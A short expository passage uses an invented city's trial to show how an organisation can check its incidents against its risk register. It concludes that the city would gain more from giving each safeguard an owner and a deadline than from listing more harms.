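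An organisation can find out which kind of failure it has by checking its incidents against its risk register. Suppose the invented city records nine incidents during the trial. Two involve harms missing from the register, which more interviews with residents might have revealed. The register listed the other seven, but the city had not set up the agreed safeguards for five of them. The city would gain more from giving each safeguard an owner and a deadline than from a longer list of harms.
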